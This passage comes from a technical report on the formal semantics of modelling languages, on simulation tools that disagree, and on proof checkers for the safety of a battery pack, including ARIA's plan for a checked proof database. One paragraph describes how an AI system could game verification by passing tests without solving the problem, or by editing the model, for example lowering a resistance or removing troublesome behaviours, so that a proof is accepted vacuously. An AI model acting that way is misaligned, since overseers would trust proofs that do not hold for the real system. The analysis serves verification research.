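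In this scheme, combining two models keeps only the behaviours that both allow, so the combination means Sem(m) ∩ Sem(n). Adding a model can therefore only remove behaviours, so a safety claim proved for m still holds after n is added, even if n contradicts m and no behaviour is left. Grönniger and colleagues count a collection of models as consistent only if at least one behaviour satisfies them all.

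They still don't want to fix the rule completely. A language may have "semantic variation points", where users choose between interpretations, as long as someone has listed the options and toolmakers can state which ones they implement. A proof can allow for this by including the chosen option among its assumptions. Grönniger and colleagues put their definitions into Isabelle, a proof assistant, so that a program can check them. Their worked example is a small language for class diagrams, which is very different from a model of the physics of a battery.

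### What Modelica's specification defines

The Modelica Association's *Modelica® Language Specification version 3.7-dev* gives the language's semantics as rules for translating any model into a "flat" structure with no components. The association's *Appendix B Modelica DAE Representation* lists the steps. The translator expands every component into its own equations, replaces each connection with equations for the potentials and flows, and turns step-by-step algorithms and when-clauses into sets of equations. When-clauses are instructions for events, such as switching on a fan as the pack passes 50 °C. For the air-cooled pack, the result is the familiar list of eight equations.

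Much of this definition is in prose. In version 3.4 of the specification, the Modelica Association explained a when-equation as "conceptually equivalent" to certain equations with special if-expressions, and then gave examples. The Association's *Modelica Revision History* lists "Flattening is clearly specified" among the changes in that version, which came out in April 2017, after industry had been using Modelica for 17 years.

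Flattening also operates on whole systems. *A Compositional Semantics* contrasts it with definitions in which each component has its own meaning and the system's meaning follows from these. This is not a drawback for a simulator, which only runs complete systems, but a supplier who wants to prove a contract for a single battery cell needs a meaning for the cell alone.

The rules end at a list of equations. Working out which behaviours those equations allow requires a definition of a solution. The equations are differential-algebraic, meaning that some give rates of change and others are plain constraints, such as two temperatures being equal. Mathematicians understand such systems reasonably well while the same equations stay in force, according to *The Mathematical Foundations of Physical Systems Modeling Languages* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain, 2020). But Modelica also lets an event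 replace some equations with others. Definitions of a solution for that case exist in particular fields, such as the mechanics of colliding bodies, but none covers everything a modeller can write.

### Two shafts and a clutch

Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain show the difficulty with an ideal clutch between two shafts. Suppose that one shaft has an inertia J₁ of 1 kg m² and spins at 100 rad/s, while the other has an inertia J₂ of 3 kg m² and is at rest. With speeds ω and torques τ, and ignoring friction, the model is

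J₁ · dω₁/dt = τ₁ and J₂ · dω₂/dt = τ₂

clutch open: τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 0

clutch locked: ω₁ = ω₂ and τ₁ + τ₂ = 0

Conservation of angular momentum determines the speed after the clutch locks. The angular momentum is 1 · 100 + 3 · 0 = 100 before and (1 + 3) · ω after, so both shafts turn at 25 rad/s. The kinetic energy falls from 5,000 J to 1,250 J. The other 3,750 J leave the mechanical model, and in a real clutch they heat the plates. The final speed and the energy loss don't depend on how abruptly the plates grip. A friction torque of 750 N m would bring both shafts to 25 rad/s in a tenth of a second, and 7,500 N m would do so in a hundredth. In the ideal clutch the torque is infinite and acts for no time, but its product with time is still 75 N m s.

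The model contains no statement about momentum, however, and its equations conflict at the moment of locking, since they require 100 to equal 0. If a behaviour has to satisfy the equations at every instant and speeds cannot jump, no behaviour gets past the locking. If the simulation may instead restart from any state that satisfies the locked equations, every common speed is allowed, including 60 rad/s, at which the shafts would have 7,200 J, more than they started with. To allow only 25 rad/s, the semantics must include a further rule about what carries over from before the locking to after it. The same text therefore allows no behaviour after the locking, infinitely many or exactly one, depending on a rule that the text doesn't contain.

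Benveniste and colleagues ran a version of this model in two Modelica tools, OpenModelica and the commercial program Dymola. Their shafts had inertias of 1 and 2, starting speeds of 1 and 1.5 rad/s and a little friction, and the clutch locked after five seconds. By then friction had slowed the shafts to about 0.95 and 1.45 rad/s, so the common speed should have been about 1.29 rad/s. Both tools accepted the model, but both simulations stopped at five seconds because of a division by zero. The tools analyse a model's structure once, on the assumption that it never changes. While the clutch is open, they use one equation to calculate the torque. When the clutch locks, the torque's coefficient in that equation becomes zero, and the program still divides by it.

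A toolbox for Mathematica, a general mathematics program, did produce a result, but the angular momentum changed at the locking. Slightly different speeds before locking also led to very different speeds afterwards. Benveniste and colleagues think Mathematica probably treats the locking as a fresh start and accepts any common speed. This is worse than a crash for someone who wants to rely on the model, because the output looks like a valid answer.

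### A restart rule that works for many models

Their remedy is to have the compiler, the part of a tool that translates the model, derive the missing rule. The 2020 version uses infinitely small time steps. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Methods for handling mode changes in multimode DAE systems*, use an ordinary small step ε instead. For the clutch, let ω be the common speed one step after locking:

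J₁ · (ω − 100) = ε · τ₁

J₂ · (ω − 0) = ε · τ₂

τ₁ + τ₂ = 0

The compiler can't just set ε to zero, because the torques would vanish from the first two lines and leave the contradictory equations ω = 100 and ω = 0. It first has to work out which variables grow without limit as ε shrinks. Here these are the torques, so it treats the products ε · τ₁ and ε · τ₂ as the unknowns. These products also sum to zero, so adding the first two lines gives 4ω = 100, and ω is 25 rad/s. The result conserves momentum although nobody wrote that as a separate equation, because it follows from the condition that the torques sum to zero. A Modelica connection imposes the same kind of condition on flows.

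The analysis looks only at which variables occur in which equations, so it can run before anyone has entered the numbers and warn the modeller that an event is underspecified. In one example, a ball hangs on a string that suddenly goes taut. If an outside signal triggers the change, rather than the string reaching its full length, the algorithm determines the ball's position afterwards and reports that its velocity is undetermined.

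The algorithm finds no restart if a shaft's acceleration depends nonlinearly on the torque, because the square of an infinite torque, for example, has no sensible value. It can also fail when the same physics is written differently. When Benveniste and colleagues rewrote the clutch in terms of sums and differences of speeds and torques, the new equations passed the structural test but did not determine the speeds. They still know of no definition of a solution for switching models in general, and they leave chains of several instantaneous events to future work.

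The ordinary version of the ball on a string poses a further problem for proofs. Its equations don't determine whether the ball bounces back when the string goes taut or keeps the string taut. Benveniste and colleagues treat the case without a bounce, and their rule produces that behaviour. The choice is reasonable for a simulation, which needs a single continuation. But a verifier that adopted the rule would prove its claim only for balls that don't bounce, and the modeller might never have decided to assume that.

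### Proofs that hold because nothing happens

Suppose the battery's coolant pump runs off a motor through an ideal clutch, which locks when the pack reaches 50 °C. Suppose also that the verifier uses the strict semantics, in which no behaviour continues after the clutch locks. Every temperature history of the pack then ends at 50 °C or below, and the verifier correctly proves that the pack never exceeds 60 °C. It would also prove this if the pump were broken or the charging current were ten times as high.

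Logicians call such a claim vacuously true. It holds for the same reason as a claim about a contradictory model, except that here only the histories that continue after the clutch locks are missing. The test for contradictory models doesn't catch this, because every starting state has a behaviour, although it ends too early. A behaviour can also end too early without a contradiction. If a modelled ball bounces for one second, then half a second, then a quarter and so on, infinitely many bounces fit into two seconds, and no behaviour continues past that point.

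The crudest way for verification engineers to check for vacuity is to try to prove something absurd, for example that no charge ever lasts longer than ten minutes. If the proof succeeds, the model has lost the behaviours that matter. Engineers can also look for a witness, a concrete history that passes through the event and reaches the end of the charge. Or they can delete part of the model, such as the pump, and rerun the original proof. If it still succeeds, the cooling played no part in it, which may be fine at a low current but is a warning at a high one. A witness covers only one history, so the most thorough check is a separate proof that every behaviour can continue until the end of the period in question.

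The same error is harder to notice in a probabilistic model. Suppose one charge in ten triggers the clutch and half of those charges would overheat, so the true risk is 5%. If the model's histories end when the clutch is triggered, the verifier finds no overheating and computes a risk of zero. Summing the probabilities of all outcomes at the end of the charge would expose the mistake, because they total 0.9 instead of 1.

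The cautious convention counts any history that stops early as harm. The verifier then can't certify the pump until someone states what happens when the clutch locks, but the statement needn't be exact. In the two-shaft example, a modeller who doesn't trust momentum conservation could allow any common speed from −50 to 50 rad/s, the range in which the shafts have no more energy than before. The real value of 25 rad/s is in that range, so a claim proved for the whole range holds for the real shafts. The model has one exact meaning, although it allows many behaviours.

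### SysML and its kernel language

The first version of SysML, a diagram language for systems engineering, was built on UML. Grönniger and colleagues point out that UML had become a standard without a formal semantics, although researchers had debated one for more than ten years. In a diagram of the charging software, for example, one arrow might lead from the state "charging" to "cooling" when the pack passes 50 °C, and another from "charging" to "fault" when a sensor fails. If both happen at once, the diagram alone may not specify which arrow the software follows. A precise semantics could allow either, and a verifier would then check both. If each toolmaker chooses one instead, a proof based on one tool's choice doesn't cover what happens when the software follows the other arrow.

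SysML 2.0 addresses this through its kernel language, KerML. The core of KerML treats each type as a set of things. It uses first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") to state the conditions that an interpretation of a model must meet. If a model declares that a liquid-cooled pack is a kind of battery pack, then in every valid interpretation the set of battery packs includes all the liquid-cooled packs. Concepts such as actions and states come from a library that builds on this core. A model's meaning is the collection of interpretations that satisfy all the conditions, which is the form that Grönniger and colleagues recommend.

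The logic covers only what engineers express in the language itself. Trinh, Ciccozzi and colleagues (2025), in *M, Toolchain and Language for Reusable Model Compilation*, object that toolmakers often rely on "opaque" behaviour, including in SysML v2. An opaque action contains program code in another language. For example, KerML can specify when the action "limit the current" starts and which values go in and out, but the calculation may be a few lines of Python that the logic doesn't interpret. According to Trinh and colleagues, this makes a model's meaning less clear and more likely to change when someone translates the model for another tool.

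They make the criticism in passing, without an example or a count of how common the practice is, and they are promoting a language of their own. The problem is real, though, and its severity depends on what the verifier assumes about the box. If the Python code may return any current, a verifier can't prove much about the temperature. But if a small check after the box blocks any current above 175 A, the proof no longer depends on what is in the box. Opaque code is therefore most harmful in the model of the physical surroundings, since no check can limit what the real battery does.

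### Breadth against precision

A language is easier to define exactly if it covers less. Researchers who verify systems with discrete modes and continuous physics usually first restrict the class of systems, and their theorems hold for that class. Trinh and colleagues note that such simplifications make it hard to apply the methods directly to large, intricate systems. Benveniste and colleagues stress that a Modelica compiler, by contrast, has to handle any model a user submits and must accept or reject it without knowing whether a solution exists. Modelica's designers chose breadth, and the clutch illustrates one drawback of that choice.

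ARIA's programme aims for both. Its theory teams are to write what Ammann calls a "reference definition", which should include formal semantics, operators for composition and a library of results about it. The dynamics may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic. A nondeterministic model gives a set of possible next states without probabilities. The state space may be infinite, or even infinite-dimensional. The only restriction Ammann names is that it be σ-compact, which roughly means that countably many closed, bounded pieces can cover it, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the number line. Any model whose state is a finite list of real numbers meets this condition.

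Defining one exact meaning for world models is a different task from defining one for Modelica, where nobody has found a general notion of solution for deterministic equations with switching. In an equation-based language, a behaviour is whatever satisfies the equations, and the modeller may not notice when nothing does. The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues instead return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. The modeller has to supply that set even for the moment when the clutch locks, and a program can detect an empty set and reject the model. A definition built on such transitions would therefore probably avoid the worst of the clutch problem.

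The difficulty then moves to translation, because engineers keep their knowledge in libraries of equations. A translator from Modelica into ARIA's languages would need a restart rule for every event, either from the modeller or from an algorithm like that of Benveniste and colleagues. Whichever rule it uses becomes part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the real system. Ammann expects this base to shrink towards the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and she wants people to audit what remains. The clutch's equations don't contain the restart rule, so an auditor who read only the equations would miss it.

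### The case for loose languages

Engineers can fairly reply that they have managed without formal definitions. Industry used Modelica for years before its designers had specified flattening clearly, and UML spread without a formal semantics. Many models exist to help people talk to each other, and for that purpose a definition in logic would add work for little benefit. When a model is meant to predict something, engineers compare the prediction with a measurement. Trinh and colleagues criticise loose semantics, but they describe model validation as an established and explicit part of simulation practice. An engineer who measures 25 rad/s on a test bench will reject a simulation that gives 60 without needing to know whether the fault lies in the physics, the language or the software.

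Engineers also know how to avoid these problems. In another example, Benveniste and colleagues model the railway air brake that George Westinghouse patented in 1868. The model didn't run correctly in Modelica with an ideal one-way valve, but a smoothed valve from the standard library, which opens gradually, fixed this. Someone has to tune the smoothing to the time scales of the whole system. Smoothing can also be more realistic, since a clutch that slips for a hundredth of a second is closer to a real clutch than one that locks instantly. For ordinary design work this is a strong defence, and a formal semantics would probably not have prevented many failures that testing missed.

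It is weaker for proofs, because measurements validate a model together with the way a particular tool interprets it. Suppose that an engineer has compared a hundred simulated clutch engagements with a test bench and found good agreement. If the verifier reads the same file under a different restart rule, those comparisons are evidence about a different set of behaviours and don't support the proof. The verifier and the simulator have to share one semantics, at least for the parts of the language that the model uses. Even then, people want a proof mainly for conditions that nobody has tested. Ammann's plan includes a modest version of the engineers' habit for this purpose, a monitor that would check whether incoming observations are consistent with the model while the system runs. The monitor also needs an exact semantics, since it can raise an alarm only if the model rules something out.

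## How far a result depends on the software that computes it

Even when a model has one exact meaning, the program that simulates it only approximates the solution. To turn model text into numbers, a simulation tool flattens the model, rearranges the equations, chooses which variables to integrate, finds starting values, steps through time and detects events. The modeller controls only some of the decisions made in these steps, and most of the decisions can change the result.

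### From text to a calculation

Before a tool can flatten a model into the list of equations described earlier, it has to load some version of each library the model uses. The release notes that Wolfram reproduces for version 4.1.0 of Modelica's standard library list 26 bug fixes that may change simulation results "for the better". They also list 18 changes that may break older models, including some to basic numerical constants. An engineer who updates the library can therefore get different results from an unchanged model.

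Next, the tool chooses which unknown to calculate from each equation and puts the calculations in order. If the air-cooled pack is at temperature T, its eight equations become eight assignments. The warm end of the cooling path is at T, the cold end is at 25 °C, the heat flow is 25 · (T − 25), and so on until the last assignment gives dT/dt. Some equations can be solved for either of two unknowns, and the choice matters if the rearranged equation divides by something that can become zero. Both Modelica tools failed on the clutch because of such a division.

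The tool must also decide which variables to integrate over time. Suppose two battery modules touch so closely that the modeller sets T₁ = T₂. Each module has its own equation for how fast its temperature changes, but only one temperature can vary freely. The tool differentiates the constraint to get dT₁/dt = dT₂/dt, uses this to find the heat flow between the modules, integrates one temperature and copies it to the other. If it integrated both, small errors could make the two temperatures differ.

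Either temperature will do for the modules, but the choice of which variable to integrate matters for a pendulum on a rigid one-metre rod, whose position satisfies x² + y² = 1. If the tool integrates x and calculates y = −√(1 − x²), the result is right while the weight is below the pivot. Above the pivot, y has the wrong sign, and near the horizontal, a tiny error in x causes a large one in y. Tools can avoid this by switching between x and y during the run, and OpenModelica (2026) enables this switching when it tests Modelica's standard library.

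### Two solutions at the start

A modeller can set a starting value directly or give an equation for it, such as x² = 4. Most tools solve nonlinear equations with Newton's method, which here repeatedly replaces x with (x + 4/x)/2. A guess of 1 leads to 2.5, 2.05, 2.0006 and so on towards 2, while a guess of −1 leads to −2. Modelica's default guess is usually zero, where this formula divides by zero. Both 2 and −2 satisfy the equation, so the guess determines which one the simulation starts from, and the modeller may not have chosen that guess.

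The same thing happens with a real circuit. Suppose that a 400 V pack with a resistance of 0.05 Ω supplies 39.5 kW to a motor. The current must satisfy

(400 − 0.05 · I) · I = 39,500

The solutions are 100 A, which heats the pack with 500 W, and 7,900 A, which heats it with 3.1 MW. Newton's method finds the first from any starting guess below 4,000 A and the second from any starting guess above that. An engineer who sees 100 A has no reason to suspect another solution.

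A prover can't rely on a guess. Either it has to show that the pack is safe at both currents, which is impossible here, or the modeller has to add an assumption such as I < 4,000. The assumption is reasonable, since no pack of this type could deliver 7,900 A for long, but it is a claim about the physical battery, and the simulation relied on it without anyone writing it down.

### Time steps that create heat, and steps that hide it

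To move through time, the tool replaces the continuous equation with a series of steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step lasts for the whole step. At 100 A the small pack warms from 25 °C towards 45 °C and never passes it. With a step of 5,000 s, explicit Euler gives

25, 75, 0, 112.5 °C

At 25 °C the pack warms by 0.01 K/s, so a 5,000 s step adds 50 degrees. At 75 °C it is losing 750 W, so the next step removes 75 degrees. Each step multiplies the distance from 45 °C by 1 − h/2,000, where h is the step in seconds, so the factor here is −1.5. With a step of 3,000 s the factor is −0.5, and the method gives 25, 55, 40 and 47.5 °C. The overshoot comes entirely from the solver, although the temperatures look plausible for a pack that overshoots and settles.

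Implicit Euler uses the rate at the end of the step instead. With the same 5,000 s step it gives 25, 39.3, 43.4 and 44.5 °C, and for this model it never passes 45 °C whatever the step. Engineers like such methods because they remain stable, but the stability can be false. Suppose that a faulty pack produces 500 W at 45 °C and another 50 W for each degree above that, while the cooling path still removes only 25 W more per degree. A pack at 48 °C then heats up faster and faster, and after 5,000 s the model's temperature is about 81.5 °C. Implicit Euler with a 5,000 s step gives

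48, 43, 46.3, 44.1 °C

so the simulated pack calms down to 45 °C. Explicit Euler's 112.5 °C would at least have alarmed someone.

These steps are far too long for the problem. A good tool would avoid them by estimating the error of each step and shortening the step if the estimate exceeds a tolerance, which is one part in a million in OpenModelica's tests. For smooth models with sensible tolerances, the solver's error is usually much smaller than the error in measured values such as the resistance. But the tolerance applies to an estimate for one step and doesn't bound the total error. Programs that must keep up with real hardware often use a fixed step.

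A simulation can also miss an event. Suppose a safety switch opens when a cell's voltage passes 4.2 V. Tools usually detect this by checking whether the voltage is on opposite sides of the limit at the start and end of a step. If a smooth two-second surge lifts the voltage from 4.1 V to 4.3 V and back within a ten-second step, the voltage is 4.1 V at both ends, so the simulated switch never opens.

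### How often tools disagree

There is little public data on how much results depend on the software. Asghar, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) observed that some vendors had features for testing models, but only with their own tools, and that nobody had a platform for comparing results across tools. The regular tests published since then mostly compare one tool's results with stored reference curves.

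The largest recent set covers 534 example models from version 4.1.0 of the standard library. In November 2026 OpenModelica translated all of them, simulated 521 and matched the reference curves for 496, or 93% of the set. The Modelica Association's library project publishes the curves, which came from Dymola for at least one earlier version of the library. A match therefore means that two tools gave similar results, which could still be wrong. Tool developers also test against these examples most often, so the match rate for an engineer's own model may well be lower.

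FMI files did worse in a run eight days earlier, when OpenModelica (2026) exported all but one of 514 examples from library version 4.0.0 and ran the files in its companion simulator. Of the 514 examples, 485 ran and 396 (77%) matched. The two runs used different library versions and different code to execute the models, and the developers changed the rule for comparing curves between the runs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of exporting. Still, several tiny examples that sample a signal at clock ticks matched in the direct run and failed as FMI files, which suggests that the timing of events explains part of the gap.

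The battery-charging examples with a single cell matched in both runs. Neither of the two examples with a whole stack of cells has a match in the direct run. In the run that used FMI files, the simpler of these two matched on all 14 variables, but the one with a more detailed cell model failed on 25 of 26.

*Improving Interoperability of FMI-supporting Tools with Reference FMUs* (Bertsch, Mukbil and Junghanns, 2017) describes a cross-check that the FMI project organised for models exchanged between tools. Vendors of exporting tools uploaded FMI files with reference curves, and vendors of importing tools ran them and reported the results. The exporters chose what to submit, so the tests covered only some features, and when a run failed it was hard to tell which tool was at fault. OpenModelica (2020) tried 229 of the files in its simulator, but only 89 ran and 41 matched the reference curves.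 Many of the failures may have come from running Windows files on Linux through a compatibility layer.

One model in that set, a chain of coupled clutches, appears in 20 variants exported from four tools. Eight of the variants ran, and none of those matched. An error in the importing simulator could explain all eight mismatches, so they don't show that the exporting tools were wrong. But together with the failures that Benveniste and colleagues found, they fit the view that results depend most on the software when a model involves switching.

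Bertsch and colleagues tried to separate the two sides by writing 11 simple models whose code anyone can inspect and running them in ten importing tools. Five tools broke the standard's rules when they passed whole numbers or true/false values to a model. Two read a model's outputs after changing its inputs without first running a step. Most of the tools handled ordinary files well, and the team attributed most of the problems to its own strict checks. They ended the bouncing-ball test after two simulated seconds to leave out the phase in which the bounces become infinitely frequent.

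Gomes, Franceschini and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Model-Based Testing to Dynamic Evaluation of Functional Mockup Units*, tested 169 exported files from the cross-check's collection. They put each file through 1,000 random sequences of operations that the standard allows, such as starting, stepping, changing an input and resetting. Of the 169 files, 77 passed every test, 55 failed at least one and 37 crashed, mostly on a reset. In some files, an error in one running copy disturbed another, so thousands of simulations run in parallel may not be independent evidence. They didn't check whether the files' numerical results were accurate.

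The FMI project has since archived the cross-check and now offers programs that test single files. The Modelica Association's *FMI 3.0 Implementers' Guide* warns that faulty files will probably stay in use long after the vendor has fixed the tool that made them. The guide also describes trade-offs between accuracy, speed and reproducibility. A file may include its own solver, leave the integration to the importing tool, or support both, so two engineers can get different numbers from the same file.

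This evidence shows that tools often agree but that their agreement can't be assumed, which is a weak basis for claiming that a probability of harm is below one in a million. It doesn't show how often a tool has caused a wrong engineering decision, or how far a typical result lies from the exact solution of its model.

### A check that needs no solver

A safety claim often doesn't require solving the model's equations. At 100 A and the 60 °C limit, the current produces 500 W of heat and the cooling path removes 25 · 35 = 875 W. The net loss of 375 W, with a heat capacity of 50 kJ/K, lowers the temperature at 0.0075 K/s. As with the 175 A cap on the larger pack, a temperature that is falling at the limit can't cross it, and the argument doesn't depend on a solver's step size or tolerance.

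The general form of this argument, the barrier certificate, is a function B of the system's state with three properties:

- B ≤ 0 in every permitted starting state
- B > 0 in every unsafe state
- dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0, for every disturbance the model allows

For the pack, B = T − 60. If the model contains events, a further check must show that no event moves the system from B ≤ 0 to B > 0.

The third condition needs a strict inequality. If a checker accepted dB/dt ≤ 0, someone could submit B = (T − 60)³, which has the same sign as T − 60 at every temperature. Its rate of change, 3 · (T − 60)² · dT/dt, is zero at 60 °C however fast the pack is heating, so the checker would certify any battery, even an unsafe one.

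With more variables, certificates become hard to find but remain easy to check. Suppose that the pack has a core and a casing with separate temperatures. The core produces 500 W and passes 50 W to the casing for each degree of difference, and the casing passes 25 W per degree to the air at 25 °C. The limit of 60 °C for the core isn't enough for a proof on its own, because a casing at 60 °C would remove no heat from it. The proof also needs a limit for the casing, and 49 °C works:

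- Core at 60 °C, casing at most 49 °C: 500 W in, at least 550 W out.
- Casing at 49 °C, core at most 60 °C: at most 550 W in, 600 W out.

Neither temperature can pass its limit, so a pack that starts within both limits stays within them. At 48 °C the casing would gain heat, and at 50 °C the core's balance would be exactly zero. The description of the battery doesn't include the number 49, and a model with hundreds of variables may need hundreds of such numbers. Checking these numbers takes only arithmetic, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

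Proof engineers build systems around this split between an untrusted search and a small checker. A simulator is still useful in the search, because a run that overheats refutes a proposed limit and may suggest a better one.

### KeYmaera X and Isabelle

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from André Platzer's research group, applies the idea to systems that combine software with physics. Its users state the claim about the pack as

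T ≤ 60 → [T′ = (500 − 25 · (T − 25)) / 50,000] T ≤ 60

The brackets stand for every possible run of what is inside them. The formula means that if the temperature is at most 60 °C at the start, it stays at most 60 °C however long the equation governs it. A small core contains the axioms and rules of the logic. The much larger programs that search for proofs can produce a theorem only through that core, so an error in the search can't make a false formula pass.

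The physics in such a proof eventually reduces to arithmetic, here to 500 − 875 < 0. Large models lead to inequalities in many variables, which KeYmaera X passes to outside programs such as Mathematica or Z3. These programs are big and the proof depends on their answers, so the software that people must trust is small only if one doesn't count them.

When nobody can find a barrier, or when the question is where the system will be after ten minutes, a solver can compute not a single number but an interval that certainly contains the solution. For the small pack at 25 °C and a step of 200 s, the solver can begin with a trial range of 25 to 27 °C. Within that range the pack warms at 0.009 to 0.010 K/s, so during the step it never cools and gains at most 2 degrees. This confirms that the temperature stays in the range and shows that after 200 s it lies between 26.8 and 27.0 °C. The exact value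 is 26.90 °C.

For this equation, the method cannot verify any interval when the step is longer than 2,000 s, which includes the 5,000 s step at which explicit Euler gave a misleading result. The solver then has to shorten the step or give up, but it never returns a wrong answer.

Fabian Immler used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a solver of this type is correct, including its handling of rounding errors. He applied it to the Lorenz equations, a chaotic model from meteorology, to confirm the calculations behind an earlier computer-assisted proof about them. Users then have to trust Isabelle's small core and the software that runs the verified program, rather than the solver itself.

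Enclosures tend to widen. If the pack starts anywhere between 20 and 30 °C, the simple method above gives 21.25 to 32.5 °C after 200 s, a wider interval than at the start. The true range narrows to between 22.4 and 31.4 °C, because a cooler pack warms faster. The simple method loses this link between temperature and warming rate. Better solvers, including Immler's, preserve it but need more computation. An enclosure also covers only the period that the solver has stepped through, while a barrier covers all time.

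### ARIA's proof-checking store

ARIA's programme plans to build the small checker into a shared database. Under the plan Ammann set out in May 2026, the database would hold models, specifications and proofs, and many AI agents could work in it in parallel. An agent could be required to supply a proof with whatever it adds, and the database would check the proof before accepting the entry. Every stored theorem would then be true, "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". The database would also store certificates with their models, and counterexamples to failed certificates, so that agents can use both in their next search.

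Ammann wants checking to run in parallel, close to the AI model that writes the proofs, and without rechecking everything after each addition, but these features add code that can contain mistakes. If someone corrects the battery pack's cooling coefficient from 25 to 20 W per degree, the database has to find every theorem that used the old value. If it misses one, a proof that relies on the old value stays on record as valid. Occasionally rechecking everything with a slow, simple program would catch this, though Ammann's plan doesn't mention it.

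Dalrymple gave another argument for such a checker when ARIA announced the change of programme. An AI system in training can learn to pass tests without solving the problem, but a proof must cover all cases, so its checker is much harder to fool. This holds as long as someone else sets the statement to be proved. If the same AI system also edits the model, it can get a proof accepted by lowering the resistance from 0.05 to 0.005 Ω, or by removing the behaviours that cause trouble so that the proof holds vacuously.

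### What still has to be right

A small checker removes the solver from the trusted base, along with the choice of variables, the starting guesses and the step size. Apart from the truth of the model itself, five things remain:

- Parsing. The checker works on an internal form of the model, and another program produces that form from the text. Microsoft Excel evaluates −3^2 as 9, while Modelica and ordinary mathematics give −9. If a modeller and a parser differ on such a rule, the proof is about another equation.
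- Units. A limit of 60 °C is 333 K. If someone copies 333 into a model that uses degrees Celsius, the verifier will easily prove that the pack never exceeds 333 °C. Modelica lets authors attach units to variables, which helps only if the authors do so and the tool checks them.
- The checker and its rules. The cubed barrier shows that a single wrong symbol is enough to admit false proofs. A short program is easier to inspect, and several people can write independent versions and compare the results.
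- Real and floating-point numbers. Proofs usually use exact numbers, while computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1. A controller that counts tenths of a second and stops a current pulse when the total reaches 1 therefore runs for eleven ticks, although the proof assumed ten. A margin of 375 W makes rounding in the heat balance irrelevant, but a comparison like this one has no margin.
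- The match between the verified and the installed controller. Suppose that the proof assumes a controller which reads the temperature continuously and cuts a 300 A current at 59 °C. At that current the small pack warms by 0.073 K/s. If the installed version reads the temperature only every 20 s, the pack can reach about 60.5 °C before the controller reacts.

The last item matters most for AI controllers, because developers often compress a neural network before installing it or retrain it later, and a proof about the original network doesn't cover the new one. The 110 A cap from the contract example avoids this problem because the proof then doesn't depend on the network. The installed system has far fewer conditions to meet: the cap must be in place, nothing may bypass it, and the charger must deliver the commanded current.

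## The conditions under which a component model holds

A proof can pass its checker, and the current cap can work as intended, even though the model behind them is wrong for the battery in the car. Often that model was right for other batteries. The air-cooled pack's equation contains a resistance measured on particular cells and a cooling coefficient measured with a clean filter. A model's validity domain is the range of conditions within which it is accurate enough for its purpose. Engineers who reuse a component model may use it outside its domain without noticing, because libraries record domains unevenly.

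### How libraries record a domain

Modelica lets modellers write a component model's domain of validity as an assertion, a condition that the tool checks during the run. In the Modelica Association's example, a fluid model uses a curve fitted to measured properties. The curve is accurate between 250 and 400 K and reasonable between 200 and 500 K, so the model has an assertion for each range. The tool warns the user and continues if the temperature leaves the narrow range, and reports an error if it leaves the wide one.

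A modeller can also give a variable a minimum and a maximum. Modelica Association's *Classes, Predefined Types, and Declarations* defines these limits as an assertion at the error level. If the modeller sets none, the limits are the largest numbers the computer can represent, so the language allows a pack temperature of a billion degrees.

An error aborts the current evaluation but doesn't always end the run. The tool may try again with a shorter step, which is sensible because a solver's trial values often stray outside the domain on the way to a solution inside it. Some tools are more lenient than the language. Around 2018, in *OMC accepts invalid nonlinear system solutions*, Casella gave OpenModelica an equation with solutions near −0.5 and 2.64 for a variable whose declared minimum was 0. The tool returned −0.5, printed a warning and reported that the simulation had "finished successfully".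 The developers then added a setting that turns the warning into an error, but kept the warning as the default. In Simscape, a commercial language for physical models, a model's author can choose an error, a warning or no reaction, according to MathWorks.

Much of a model's domain of validity never gets into its code. In *Continuous Development and Management of Credible Modelica Models* (2021), Gall, Otter and colleagues asked for a language element that defines this domain, so that it would no longer appear only in the documentation. They also explain that measured data need more care than physical laws. A law usually has well-known assumptions and holds over a wide range, whereas a measurement includes every influence present at the time, even those nobody noticed, and is valid only under the same circumstances. They advise setting measured tables to report an error when a run goes beyond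 the last entry, which works for quantities that have a column in the table. If somebody measured the pack's cooling at sea level and the table has no column for altitude, driving in the mountains, where thin air cools less, will not trigger the error.

The library for checking requirements that Gall and colleagues describe usefully reports each requirement as satisfied, violated or not tested. A run in which a component left its domain of validity is best counted as "not tested", even if the simulated temperatures look good.

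### Credibility records and standards

Otter, Reiner and colleagues have since proposed a way to record how far each number in a model can be trusted. *Towards Modelica Models with Credibility Information* (2022) attaches to each parameter its origin, calibration and uncertainty, with at least a nominal value and lower and upper limits. The limits are required even where a probability distribution is known, because without them a normal distribution would give every resistor a small chance of negative resistance. If some parameters have only limits and others have distributions, a simulation study produces a set of distributions, as do the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues.

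The open-source package *Credibility* implements these records for single numbers and one-dimensional tables. For a measured table, Otter and colleagues' method stores a lower and an upper curve, and a single random number moves the whole curve between them. This keeps the simulated curves physically plausible. But a real curve might lie near the lower limit at one end and near the upper limit at the other, and a verifier would have to cover such curves too. The records also describe the parameters but not the equation they appear in, so limits on the cooling coefficient don't establish whether heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference.

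Two standards start from the decision that a model informs. NASA developed NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During that flight, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of insulating foam with a program calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller. Under the standard, teams rate their results on eight factors, such as validation, the origin of the input data and the model's history of use. They must also document the model's limits of operation and warn decision-makers if an analysis exceeded them.

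The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 in 2018 for models that support decisions about medical devices. A team first states the "context of use", meaning the model's exact role in a decision. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do, and the evidence has to match that risk. Finally, the team judges how well the conditions of the validation tests match the context of use.

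Both standards would probably have helped with the foam, but neither produces a result a verifier can use, because a rating of 3 out of 4 for validation is neither a set of conditions nor a probability. When a gatekeeper relies on a proof alone to decide whether an AI system may act, the decision depends entirely on the model, so by V&V 40's logic the model needs the strongest evidence wherever an accident would be serious.

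### Ariane 5

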